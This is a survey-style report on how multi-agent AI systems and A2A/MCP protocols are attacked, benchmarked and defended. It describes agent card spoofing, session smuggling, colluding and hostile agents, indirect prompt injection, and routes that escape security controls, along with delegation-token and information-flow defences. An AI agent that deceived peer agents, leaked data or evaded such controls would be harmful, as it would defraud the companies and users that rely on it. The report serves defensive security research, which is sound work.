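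AgentDojo's security check examines the environment after the run. This works when the attack makes a payment, but a leak between agents may change nothing that the check examines. In Keysight's simulation of a poisoned agent card, a test that checked only the hotel bookings would find the correct booking and miss the stolen payment details. Unit 42's first demonstration left even less for such a test to detect, because the financial assistant leaked the conversation in its replies to another agent.

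The definition of success also matters. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* recommends separating three levels. In model compromise, hostile text changes what the model writes. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan, memory or chosen action. System impact requires a verifiable change of state that is unauthorised, harmful or persistent. If an expense assistant drafts a fraudulent payment and the bank blocks it, the agent has been compromised but the payment has had no system impact. A leak is harder to classify, because sending information to a remote agent doesn't change the company's own records.

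To count leaks, testers have to read the messages between agents and decide beforehand what each agent may know. For example, they can plant canary tokens, unique strings that appear only in private fields, and search the messages for them. *EAIR* (2026), a set of tests for company systems with several agents, uses such tokens in employee, financial and security records. The search takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it finds only exact copies. It would miss an agent's remark that someone earns slightly more than her manager, which leaks salary information without repeating a token.

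### Lists of risks, and when tests followed

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, began publishing on agents with a taxonomy of threats in February 2025, two months before A2A appeared. In December 2025 it condensed the work into a list of ten. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduces the list.

Two entries directly concern attacks between agents. ASI03, "Identity & Privilege Abuse", covers agents that use leaked credentials to operate far beyond their intended scope, so it overlaps with impersonation and capability escalation. ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", covers false messages that misdirect groups of agents. A hostile rate agent that asks too many questions under its own name doesn't fit either description well, because its credentials are valid and it is the true sender of its messages.

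The announcement names a real case for six of the ten entries, such as the EchoLeak attack for hijacked goals, but not for ASI03 or ASI07. Sotiropoulos and colleagues still say all ten risks come from the experience of early adopters. The list is useful as a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show how common or effective these attacks are.

As late as July 2025, *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) described quantitative security benchmarks for multi-agent systems as absent. It proposed one that would insert a malicious message at a chosen point and track the resulting damage. Some tasks would use a single agent as a baseline, and others would use a chain of agents.

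The first results came in November 2025, when *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* compared competing protocols and found that one of them, ACP, allowed data theft when its configuration was not strict. In the same month, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) published *TAMAS*, which they believed to be the first safety benchmark for multi-agent systems. OWASP had published its threat taxonomy about nine months before these tests, and its Top 10 followed shortly after them. Lee and Tiwari had published a demonstration of their self-copying attack before all of these, in October 2024.

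### TAMAS

TAMAS has five scenarios, set in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each has a team of four agents with different tools, and every task needs at least two or three of them. With ten cases for each of six attacks, the total is

5 scenarios × 6 attacks × 10 cases = 300 cases

Another 100 harmless tasks measure how useful the system is when nobody attacks. Kavathekar and colleagues ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, in the AutoGen and CrewAI frameworks.

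Three of the attacks use text. Direct injection adds an instruction to the user's request, indirect injection adds one to what the agents read, and "impersonation" adds to the request a claim that someone in authority wants it done. The other three use hostile team members, which the testers create by changing an agent's standing instructions. A Byzantine agent gives wrong or nonsensical output, colluding agents work together towards a harmful goal, and contradicting agents give conflicting information to derail the task.

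The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in AutoGen, averaged over the ten models using the published results for each model. In Magentic-One an orchestrator assigns the work, in Round Robin the agents take fixed turns, and in Swarm each agent chooses which agent acts next.

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| "Impersonation" | 78% | 80% | 82% |
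| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |

In the second row's cases, the false claim is part of the user's own request. They involve no false agent card, stolen credential or second agent to imitate. The success rate of about 80% shows that the models gave weight to claims of authority they couldn't check, but it isn't an estimate of how often an expense assistant would accept an impostor as its rate agent.

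The figures for colluding agents are low partly because of the scoring. In several cases one agent carried out its part of the harmful task and the other failed, which lowered the score even though the first agent's actions, such as deleting records, could still do harm.

The arrangement of the agents made the most difference to indirect injection, which succeeded about twice as often with fixed turns as with an orchestrator. With the orchestrator, the average success rate was 15.6% for closed models and 39.2% for open ones. Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is also a single point of failure.

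A language model, aided by checks on which tools the agents called, classifies each run as an immediate refusal, a late refusal, a failed attempt or a success. AgentDojo's designers had avoided such a judge, but Kavathekar and colleagues used one because the logs were too complex for simple rules. They compared its verdicts with human ones.

They also combine safety and usefulness in a single score. The published figures match the harmonic mean:

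effective robustness = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

GPT-4o with Magentic-One had a safety score of 36.52 and completed 79% of the harmless tasks, which gives a combined score of 49.95. The highest score, 80.70, was for Llama 3.1 8B in one of the CrewAI arrangements. It is one of the smallest models in the test, and it did well largely because it refused more often.

TAMAS adds hostile peers to the 2024 design, but their instructions are fixed before the run and they belong to a team that one developer assembled. It also doesn't run the same attacks on a single agent, so the high rates for direct injection and false authority might be just as high without a team. All ten models are from mid-2025 or earlier.

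### A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) was the first suite built specifically for A2A. It tests attacks on the official A2A demonstration systems, with scenarios in travel, healthcare and finance. Its six classes of attack cover the stages of an A2A exchange, from choosing an agent to delivering its result.

Two of the classes are ways for a hostile agent to get into a system. In agent card spoofing, the attacker publishes a false card in a public registry. In capability cloaking, the agent hides harmful functions behind an interface that passes the usual checks. Once a system has accepted the agent, the attacker can use the other four. Cycle overflow and half-open task flooding make the system slow or unavailable. Agent-side request forgery and artifact-triggered script injection threaten the confidentiality and integrity of its data. Their names resemble those of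 older attacks that make a web server send unwanted requests or a browser run hostile code.

Li, Chu and colleagues paired the attacks with ordinary tasks, so that a system couldn't look safe by refusing everything. The attacks consistently got past the default safeguards, and several succeeded every time. An adapter fits the attacks to different A2A software, which should let other teams reuse them on their own systems.

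The 100% rate on official demonstrations may not carry over to finished products, because developers write sample code to show how a standard works and often leave out the protections a finished product would have. But companies do build on such samples, and Unit 42's financial assistant came from one of Google's. The result is good evidence that A2A provides very little protection by default.

Card spoofing partly supplies the second identity that the 2024 suites lack. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who list ten ways to manipulate an agent card, point out that only two of the six attack classes in *A2ASecBench* concern cards. Agent-side request forgery is the class closest to capability escalation. None of the six, as *A2ASecBench* describes them, is a conversation in which a remote agent gradually asks its client for more than the task requires. The suite therefore omits the best-known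 form of session smuggling, even though it was designed for the protocol in which Unit 42 demonstrated that attack.

### Tests of delegation

Other tests from 2026 concentrate on authority, and some involve no attacker. *MasDrift* (August 2026) examines whether the limits a user sets are preserved when a coordinating agent divides up a job. For example, an employee might tell the expense assistant to prepare payments but not send them. If the coordinating agent then asks the payment agent to "deal with the invoices", it passes on the goal without the limit. *MasDrift* argues that a benchmark should measure four things together: whether the agents complete the task, whether they do anything unauthorised, whether they disclose too much, and at which handover the authority was lost. The last measurement would provide a record that the 2024 suites lack.

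The delegation test in *EAIR*, from October, is even simpler. An employee with few privileges asks an assistant for help with planning and never requests private data. The assistant can look up only a public directory, so it has to ask a specialist agent that can read full records, and it then passes on the answer. The test has nine cases, combining three departments with three wordings, and no prompt contains words that would alert the models to the risk.

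Testers can change whether the request includes the employee's identity and permissions, and whether the specialist is told to treat the assistant as a trusted peer or an unknown client. In one version, the request doesn't include the permissions, but the specialist has a tool for putting questions to the assistant. This version measures whether a model uses the tool to check who wants the information.

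A test suite for session smuggling needs cases where a remote agent asks questions to extract secrets and cases where it asks them out of caution. Unit 42 demonstrated the first kind with a research assistant. In *EAIR*, a question from the agent that receives the task would be a sign of caution. A company that blocked all such questions would stop the research assistant from extracting secrets, but it would also stop a careful specialist from protecting them.

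Tests without an attacker also provide a baseline. If a specialist reveals private fields in 20% of ordinary requests, an attack that succeeds 25% of the time has raised the rate only slightly. Without the baseline, the full 25% would seem to be caused by the attack.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (November 2026) studies actions that an agent's permissions allow but its delegated task doesn't. In one scenario, an insider only has to change a configuration they already control. The paper comes with a deterministic detector that other teams can run on their own logs, so they can test real work as well as invented cases.

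*Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark* (Han, 2026) proposes a common test procedure and lists tests for attacks over several rounds, confused deputies and authorisation that covers a whole session. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It has no official standing and expires in January 2027.

Another approach assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so the test doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, then checked whether the authorisation system stopped it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) bases a standard on the same assumption. Even if an attacker controls all of an agent's output, the agent should be unable to exceed its delegated authority or use a stolen credential elsewhere, and its actions should remain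 traceable.

By that standard, a default agent runtime failed against all four threats considered, which were confused deputies, stolen tokens, escalation through injection and compromised sub-agents. Of four widely used frameworks, three had no built-in confinement and one had some. Such a test doesn't depend on measuring a success rate, and it doesn't go out of date when someone writes a better attack. But it covers only what the agent is able to do, so it can miss an expense assistant that is allowed to discuss invoices with the rate agent and says too much about them.

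### The audit of 44 evaluations

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues audited existing tests. Of the 197 works they reviewed, 44 mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, including TAMAS and A2ASecBench. The audit found four gaps. The most basic is that few evaluations show whether a failure has anything to do with there being several agents, which affects how to read the other three gaps. Those concern measurement, reuse and the kinds of system tested.

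Thirteen of the 44 calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose injected text takes over two agents in a chain of four before the third refuses to act on it. The attack's success rate is 50% if you count agents and 0% if you count runs. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit in the name of the measure, along with exactly what counts as success. They also want separate figures for each stage, because a single rate for the whole run doesn't show whether the attack was stopped as it entered the system or just before a payment.

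Most of the evaluations record more than the final result. Twenty record full traces and another 20 record the agents' messages or actions, which can reveal a leak that a check of the final state would miss. But a log may show that the reader agent saw a malicious invoice and that the payment agent later paid it, without showing that one led to the other. Only one of the 20 evaluations with full traces reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even that graph wouldn't prove the cause, so the auditors recommend replaying the run with the suspected link changed or removed.

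The evaluations are also difficult to reuse. Thirty-nine of them compare two or more conditions, but their tasks, attacks and checks come in different formats. To run a TAMAS attack in the A2ASecBench environment, someone would have to write software to translate between the two formats.

The last gap matters most for impersonation. In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the set of agents is fixed before the run. The other two let agents create more agents, but under a single administrator. A company that uses A2A may have to decide whether to admit an unfamiliar agent, and later how to remove it. Most of the evaluations test neither decision. Ten use games of deception or negotiation, which resemble a company's payment system even less.

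A2ASecBench is one of the 42 that use a fixed set of agents, and it tests false cards, so a suite with a fixed set can still test some parts of discovery. It can't test cases in which trust changes over time, such as a rate agent that behaves well for a month and then gets a new owner.

### Nine dimensions of prompt injection

Two months later, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, examined nine benchmarks for indirect prompt injection. They describe each attack along nine dimensions, with two categories in each:

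| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text or several |
| Visibility | Visible to the user or hidden |
| Readability | Plain or in need of decoding |
| Condition | Always active or only under a stated condition |
| Effect on the agent | Leaves the agent itself unchanged or modifies it, for example through its memory |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's request |
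| Intended effect | Changes which tools the agent uses or only the content |
| User's task | Disrupted or preserved |

The same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on the user and the system. A document's instruction to send a report to a certain address is an attack if the user asked for a summary, but legitimate if the user asked the agent to do what the document says.

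Most of the nine benchmarks cover only a small part of this range. Even when Chang and colleagues combined them, 13% of the possible pairs of categories remained untested, mostly those involving the rarer categories. Nine dimensions with two categories each give 144 such pairs, so about 19 are missing. Counting pairs can understate the gap, because an attack can combine more than two properties. A hostile rate agent would combine at least four, since its messages could come from a trusted source, arrive in several pieces, stay on topic and leave the user's task intact. Benchmarks can include every pair of these properties without including all four together.

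Chang and colleagues also used the dimensions to write new cases by changing one or more properties of 40 cases from AgentDojo's workspace. Some of the new versions succeeded where the originals had failed. As in CAISI's exercise, a low score on the original suite partly reflected which attacks its designers happened to write.

The nine dimensions were designed for injected instructions, so they don't record which agent sent a message, whether it was who it claimed to be, or whose authority the resulting action used. Filling every gap in the table would still not test for an impostor with an honest-looking card, or a server that lets a stranger into someone else's session.

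### New classes of attack or prompt injection in new places

The choice of tests depends partly on whether these attacks are all forms of prompt injection, which is disputed. If they are, adding a few more sources of text to AgentDojo might be enough. Otherwise, a model could pass every injection test and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

Several reviews support the simpler view that injection through another agent is a form of indirect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to a lack of privilege isolation between trusted and untrusted text. That cause is the same whether the text comes from an invoice or another agent. In their comparison of 40 agent safety benchmarks, Li, Fung and colleagues classify injection between agents and through protocols such as A2A as indirect prompt injection. Chang and colleagues treat messages from other agents as one more source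 of injection, alongside emails and documents. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) similarly describes attacks through tool descriptions, memory and A2A as exploiting channels that bring content into the agent's context.

Kavathekar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that collusion, contradiction and compromised team members have no equivalent in a single-agent system. Yang and colleagues add that a chain of agents can lose track of where an instruction came from, what it was for and how far its authority extended, even if each handover looks valid. Both arguments concern relations between agents, which a description of the injected text leaves out.

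The simpler view holds up well for session smuggling by a hostile peer, because the attack exploits the same weakness that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. The research assistant's attack worked through text that the financial assistant's model read and acted on. Unlike a poisoned document, the research assistant could adapt over several turns, which may change how often the attack works.

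It holds up less well for impersonation. An impostor with a plausible card and a valid login can collect invoices without giving the assistant any improper instructions. The assistant does what its user wants but sends the data to the wrong company. This is closer to a fake banking website than to prompt injection. It also holds up less well for flaws outside the model, such as CoreBreak, where no model ran on some of the attack paths.

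Capability escalation is an outcome, not a form of prompt injection, though injection is a common cause. It can also happen without an attack, as in *EAIR*'s example of an employee who asks an innocent question and might receive someone's private record. The three classes are not new in principle, since confused deputies, stolen sessions and false identities are all older than language models, but one program can now be open to all of them during a single task.

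The label also matters less than either side sometimes suggests. Chang and colleagues, who treat peer messages as ordinary injection, argue that the term "prompt injection" is already too broad for a developer to know from it which defence will work. Even someone who shares their view of peer messages therefore needs tests with trusted peers and attacks spread over several messages.

### Removing the link between agents

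Yang and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. Testers would run an attack on the full system, then remove the relation between agents that supposedly matters and measure again. In the expense example, a plain currency tool could return the same text that the rate agent used to trigger an unauthorised payment. The model, the task and the assistant's permissions would also stay the same.

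Suppose the attack succeeds 30% of the time when the text comes from the rate agent. If it also succeeds 30% of the time through the plain tool, the effect is inherited, and the second agent adds nothing to it. If it succeeds only 10% of the time through the tool, interaction between the agents has amplified an existing weakness. If it never succeeds through the tool, the failure arises only when the two agents are combined. Collusion needs a different comparison, because removing one of two colluding agents also removes the collusion being studied. Testers have to keep the group and change something within it, such as which agents can send messages to which others.

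Few evaluations include such a comparison. Of the 21 the audit found that study attacks with a possible single-agent equivalent, only six ran the attack on a single agent. Another count, which overlaps with the first, covers 36 works that study effects with no meaningful single-agent equivalent. Twelve of these varied the relation in question, and the other 24 used a different control or had no clear one.

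This comparison is hard to carry out because merging two agents into one also changes how many times a model reads the text, which tools are available together and how much history each decision can draw on. Other differences can easily slip in, as in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, where the wording of the attack changed along with its sender. Yang and colleagues advise changing one feature at a time where possible and otherwise reporting everything that changed. They also note that the result can favour the larger system, for example because honest agents might object to a manipulated message.

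An inherited effect would still matter to the company whose money the assistant paid out. But the company would have reason to look first at how the assistant handles any untrusted text, because replacing the rate agent with a simple tool would not reduce the risk.

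## Defences proposed since late 2025 and how far they have been tested

Many of the defences published since late 2025 leave the model unchanged rather than trying to make it better at ignoring bad instructions. They check who sent a message, whether the message belongs to the session, or whether anyone with authority allowed the resulting action. Researchers have tested only some of these defences against attacks, mostly on benchmarks built for a single agent.

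### Who is speaking

A signature on an agent card doesn't show which program is answering at the card's address. Red Hat is using Kagenti, a tool for managing agents on Kubernetes (which many companies use to run software across groups of servers), to link the signature to that program. When an agent starts, the platform gives it a certificate stating which account it runs under, and start-up software signs the card with the matching key. Kagenti then checks that the program serving the card runs under the expected account. If someone copies a payment agent's card and serves it from another account, the check fails.

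In audit mode, Kagenti logs the failure but still trusts the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut the agent off from most of the network. If an attacker altered the card before the software was installed, the card would still pass, because the genuine program would sign it. Red Hat is exploring a further signature, made when the software is built, to close this gap. Red Hat reports no tests. The scheme works most easily on a platform the company runs itself. To check the rate agent this way, the company would first have to trust certificates from the data firm.

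To counter false claims about skills, Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement, valid until a set date, that an agent has a particular skill. The client must already hold the third party's key and must not take it from the agent's card. This would stop an agent from inventing a qualification, but like a signed card, it wouldn't cover the agent's later behaviour, and someone would have to pay for the assessment.

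A login can also be too coarse a check if the client connects to several servers and its model reads all their messages together. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that authenticates every message. Each message carries a timestamp, a random number and a code computed with a secret key, so the client can reject forgeries and repeats. A label identifies the server behind any text written for the client's model, so the client can't mistake that text for the user's. Data can pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

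Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that AttestMCP lowered the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is little compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds a model usually takes to respond. The larger burden would fall on software vendors, who would have to issue certificates and withdraw them after a compromise.

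The 12.4% is the result of all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much authentication contributes. Authentication probably contributes little against a rate agent that has turned hostile, because that agent has a genuine key. The tests also used models and a version of MCP that date from 2024.

### Which messages belong to the session

Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A servers record which client created each context and reject messages from any other client unless the context's owner has given it access. The competitor's client in the earlier example could then no longer read or influence the expense assistant's exchanges with the rate agent. This would match the existing rule for tasks, since according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that lists tasks sees only those it has permission to see.

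The rule should add little work, since the server already has to look up the owner to find the context. When Lotfi and colleagues added it to their mathematical model, the attack no longer worked. They also added the rules for skill statements and for a signed record of delegation, with the same result. These checks show the rules close the gaps in the model, but nobody has yet shown how well they work in running A2A software.

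An ownership rule doesn't stop a hostile peer. Palo Alto Networks proposes defending against one with a technique it calls context grounding. When the expense assistant opens a session, its software records the purpose of the request (here, the kroner-to-euro rate on the invoice date) as a "task anchor". It compares each message from the rate agent with the anchor and ends the session if a message strays too far from it. An order to buy shares during a request for news would probably fail this comparison.

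It is hard to decide how far a session should be allowed to stray. A strict limit would end sessions with honest agents that need an unexpected detail, while a loose one would let an attacker reach its goal in small steps that each seem relevant. Comparing meanings also probably requires a model, which the attacker may be able to mislead. Ji and colleagues cite earlier attacks that got past trained detectors, and others in which the injected text also took over the defending model.

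Context grounding also can't detect a false answer that stays on topic, such as a wrong exchange rate. Palo Alto Networks gives no figures for how many smuggled messages the method would catch or how many legitimate sessions it would end.

### What each agent may do

Several proposals from 2026 limit an agent's authority with a signed record of who delegated what to whom. *SentinelAgent* (2026) describes each delegation as a token that states who issued it, who received it, which actions it permits, what it is for and when it expires. Each token also contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. A sequence of tokens τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ forms a valid chain if

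- a human user issued τ₀
- the receiver of each token issued the next one
- each token after the first contains the hash of the one before it.

*AgentCap* (2026), *AIP* (2026) and others add that authority can only shrink along the chain:

actions permitted by τᵢ₊₁ ⊆ actions permitted by τᵢ

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right, so an agent can pass on all or part of what it received, but no more. In *AgentCap*, a separate rule sets which types of agent may delegate to which others, and how many times.

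A chain of ordinary bearer tokens could still be stolen. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) therefore proposes that a service can require proof that whoever presents a token controls the identity named in it. Lotfi and colleagues suggest using existing internet standards for this, and tokens that only one service accepts.

### One payment through the chain

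Suppose the finance manager allows the expense assistant to pay invoices of up to 500 euros each. An invoice for 3,000 kroner arrives, and the rate agent reports 7.46 kroner to the euro, so the assistant owes the supplier 402.14 euros. It passes the payment to a separate payment agent. The chain has two tokens:

| | From the manager to the assistant | From the assistant to the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
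| Permits | Payment of invoices up to 500 euros each | One payment of 402.14 euros to this supplier |
| Accepted by | The payment system | The payment system |
| Valid for | One working day | Five minutes |

The payment agent sends both tokens to the payment system and signs the request with its own key. If the payment system follows *AgentCap*'s procedure, it starts with the newest token and works back to the manager's. It checks every signature, that the second token permits no more than the first, and that neither has been revoked. Then it compares the amount and the supplier with the token, and pays if they match. It repeats the token checks for every request, because a token can become invalid between requests.

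The rate agent has no token that the payment system would accept. If it stole a copy of the payment agent's token, it couldn't use the copy without that agent's key. An injected message might persuade the payment agent to send the money to another account, but the payment system would reject the transfer because the token specifies the supplier.

The chain gives much less protection if the rate agent misleads the assistant, because the tokens show who authorised a payment but not whether the assistant had a good reason for it. The assistant could then issue a valid token for 450 euros to a fraudster, since the manager's token covers any invoice up to 500 euros. If the rate agent reported 6.10 kroner to the euro, the assistant would pay 491.80 euros, almost 90 too much, and every check would succeed.

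A narrower first token would help. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate for the contents of a particular transaction. If the manager signed for a specific supplier and amount, the assistant couldn't substitute another payment, but the manager would have to look at every invoice.

*Provable Authority* proposes a limit on total spending as well as on each payment. With a daily limit of 2,000 euros, a fraudster could get four payments of 450 euros but not a fifth. The system reserves the amount of each payment before issuing a credential for it. Otherwise, ten requests sent at the same moment might each be checked against the full daily limit.

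The checks are fast. In *AIP*'s tests, verifying a token for a single delegation took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. Each delegation in a longer chain added 340 to 380 bytes. In a working multi-agent system on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme accounted for 0.086% of the total delay.

*AIP*'s software also rejected all 600 attacks in six categories. This is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but counting rejections can't measure how often a misled assistant would issue a valid token for a bad payment.

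A signed chain would also help the employee who received the bank archive's login request through several agents. The proposal by Lotfi and colleagues would require the request to carry the delegation record, so she could see that it came from the archive by way of the rate agent. The rate agent could then not use a credential tied to the archive. But the bank could also learn from the record which suppliers her company uses, which some companies might not want.

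### Rules about where information may flow

SEAgent, an access-control framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, allows or blocks actions based on the path that information has taken. It is a form of mandatory access control, so agents can't waive the rules.

SEAgent builds a graph of each request. The points are the user, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow links two of them whenever information passes between them. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. Agents and databases also get labels. Before a tool runs, ordinary program code checks the graph against a list of rules, then blocks the call, asks the user or allows it. The call is also allowed if no rule matches.

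One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even if a trusted agent makes the final call. SEAgent stopped the door-lock attack described earlier because the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock.

Ji and colleagues measured security on InjecAgent and AgentDojo and usefulness on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools:

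| | No defence | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Successful data theft in InjecAgent | 43–46% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database | 50–80% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |

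SEAgent wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks. Both read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrustworthy, before recording health data or booking an appointment.

These API-Bank results leave out SEAgent's memory component. SEAgent clears each agent's context after every request so that a planted instruction can't persist. A separate model then picks out the earlier items that the next request needs. In a second test with this component, average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% for an undefended agent. Most of the loss came from tasks with two tools, where correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. Those tasks also took about three times as long, although the researchers expect the memory component to save tokens in longer conversations.

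There is less evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues tested the defence against confused deputies only on the door-lock case. They also ran travel and mortgage tasks with up to nine agents. SEAgent completed slightly more of the travel tasks than an undefended system and about ten percentage points more of the mortgage tasks. But they left out the labels and rule enforcement in that test, so it can't show how much legitimate work between agents the rules would block.

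The rules could block a lot of the expense assistant's work. An invoice is untrusted outside text and a payment is a sensitive action, so the standard rule against indirect injection would forbid the assistant from reading an invoice and then paying it. The company could label invoices as trustworthy, but doctored invoices would then pass too. The rules also block any payment that uses the rate agent's rate if that agent is labelled unverified, but labelling it trusted removes the protection against it. The labels don't change during operation, so a trusted agent that turns hostile keeps its label.

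A company could instead set SEAgent to require a person's approval before each payment. The 0% attack rate comes from rules that block actions outright, so it may not apply to this setup.

### Human approval and smaller teams

Palo Alto Networks considers human approval the most effective defence against session smuggling if the request reaches the person through a channel the model can't influence. The software around the agent pauses before a sensitive action and shows a fixed form in the application or sends a notification to the person's phone, so the model writes neither the question nor the answer. In the attack on ServiceNow's chatbot, the attacker could approve the new account by sending a message in the same conversation, which a separate channel would have prevented.

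A person asked to approve a payment can still approve a fraudulent one if the information they are given is false. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an assistant that tells a finance operator a supplier payment is safe because it has checked the policy requirements. An attacker has planted a false record in the assistant's memory, which makes the check worthless, but the operator trusts it and approves the payment. Choi and colleagues' forged emails and comments also made requests for approval misleading.

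A form that takes the amount and account number directly from the payment order would at least avoid repeating the model's explanation. The finance manager could then compare the account number with the one in the supplier's contract. Palo Alto Networks also recommends showing users the agent's tool calls and its exchanges with remote agents as they happen, which helps only if someone is watching.

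Supervising every action gives a person more chances to notice an attack but also takes more attention. SEAgent's approval request shows the path the information took and offers to block the action, allow it once or always allow that path. An employee tired of being asked might choose the last option, which creates a permanent exception.

Maloyan and Namiot measured what such requests achieve when a client uses several MCP servers and one of them is malicious:

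| Data may pass between servers | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user halved the attack success rate, to 31.7%. AttestMCP asks the user by default, but the paper elsewhere reports that only 8.7% of attacks between servers succeed against it, which matches the result for the strictest setting. A company that uses the default would probably see a rate closer to 31.7%.

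The same experiments support keeping groups of agents small, which AppOmni recommended after the help-desk attack and Sotiropoulos lists as a way to contain damage. With one compromised server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the client had no other servers and 78.3% of the time when it had four others. These were tool servers connected to one client, so the figures are only indirect evidence about teams of agents. Separation can also block legitimate work, since an agent that can't contact the payment agent can't ask it to pay a genuine invoice.

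### The model, the protocol or the surrounding software

Researchers disagree about where the main fix belongs. Ji and colleagues argue against relying on the model, because a model trained to resist injection still sometimes fails and attackers can search for those failures. Maloyan and Namiot tested a simple fix of this kind by instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, which reduced the attack success rate only from 61.3% to 47.2%. Models have improved since those tests, and a better model may still be the only practical way to judge an unusual but reasonable question from a peer agent.

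Lotfi and colleagues want several of the fixes made in the protocol. Every agent in a chain has to pass on the delegation record, and if one product leaves the record out, later agents can't recover the missing part. Most of Palo Alto Networks' recommendations, by contrast, concern the client's own software.

Software around the model can enforce a rule even when an attacker has misled the model, but only for actions that pass through that software. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of security controls, including one with no controls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can inspect the tool calls that pass through it, but not a network connection that the agent's own code opens. Five paths, including scheduled jobs and processes that keep running after a tool call ends, escape every arrangement except the one with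 a control in the core of the operating system. A control there observes far more actions but can't read the contents of messages.

When one agent delegates to another, a control checks the second agent's tool calls if they go through the same component as the first agent's, but an independent remote agent may bypass the control. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths in practice and predicted the results for the rest, including delegation, from the designs.

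Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different attacks. A rule in the protocol can keep strangers out of a context but can't detect harmful questions from a hostile peer. A payment limit holds even if the model is completely fooled, but it doesn't stop the model from revealing other invoices in conversation. Yang and colleagues found that defences often block one step of an attack while another route stays open, so a company that adopts only one of these fixes is likely to remain vulnerable to some of the attacks.

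### What the standards bodies had done by late 2026

The A2A project has mainly adopted measures for login and identity. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists a standard way to verify signed cards, support for mutual TLS, and newer OAuth login methods that replace two outdated ones. Two maintainers presented these changes at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe in September 2026 as part of the first production-ready version. Version 1.0 doesn't include context ownership, a signed delegation record or third-party statements about skills, though the steering committee is discussing the first two.

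The US standards agency NIST was at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly asks questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to issue and revoke its keys. NIST took comments until 2 April. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the agency received more than 600 formal responses and was still planning a project to demonstrate the technology.

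The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had finished several of the necessary parts before A2A existed. In 2020 it published standards for exchanging tokens and for limiting a token to a particular service, and in 2023 it published one for tying a token to its holder's key. None was written specifically for AI agents. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a newer proposal called HDP, which records how authority passed from a human through a series of agents. HDP is still an Internet-Draft.

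### Recovery after a compromise

Most of this work tries to prevent an attack or stop it from spreading. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment, and stress that containing an attack doesn't undo it, because its effects may already have reached an agent's memory, a document or another agent's permissions.

Suppose the company learns that the rate agent has been hostile for a month. It can block the agent and revoke its credentials within minutes. It then has to find every payment that used a false rate, every summary that includes the agent's text and every token the assistant issued because of the agent. Some of the money may be unrecoverable. After the repairs, the company has to confirm that no altered setting or planted instruction remains.

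Delegation records help with part of this work. *AgentCap* checks for revocation at every step of a chain, so revoking the assistant's token also disables the tokens it issued. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more selective method, VERA, in which an agent shared by several departments keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If finance revoked the records agent's authority, for example, human resources could keep using it. Neither method finds false information an agent has already copied into its memory, or recovers money the company has already paid.
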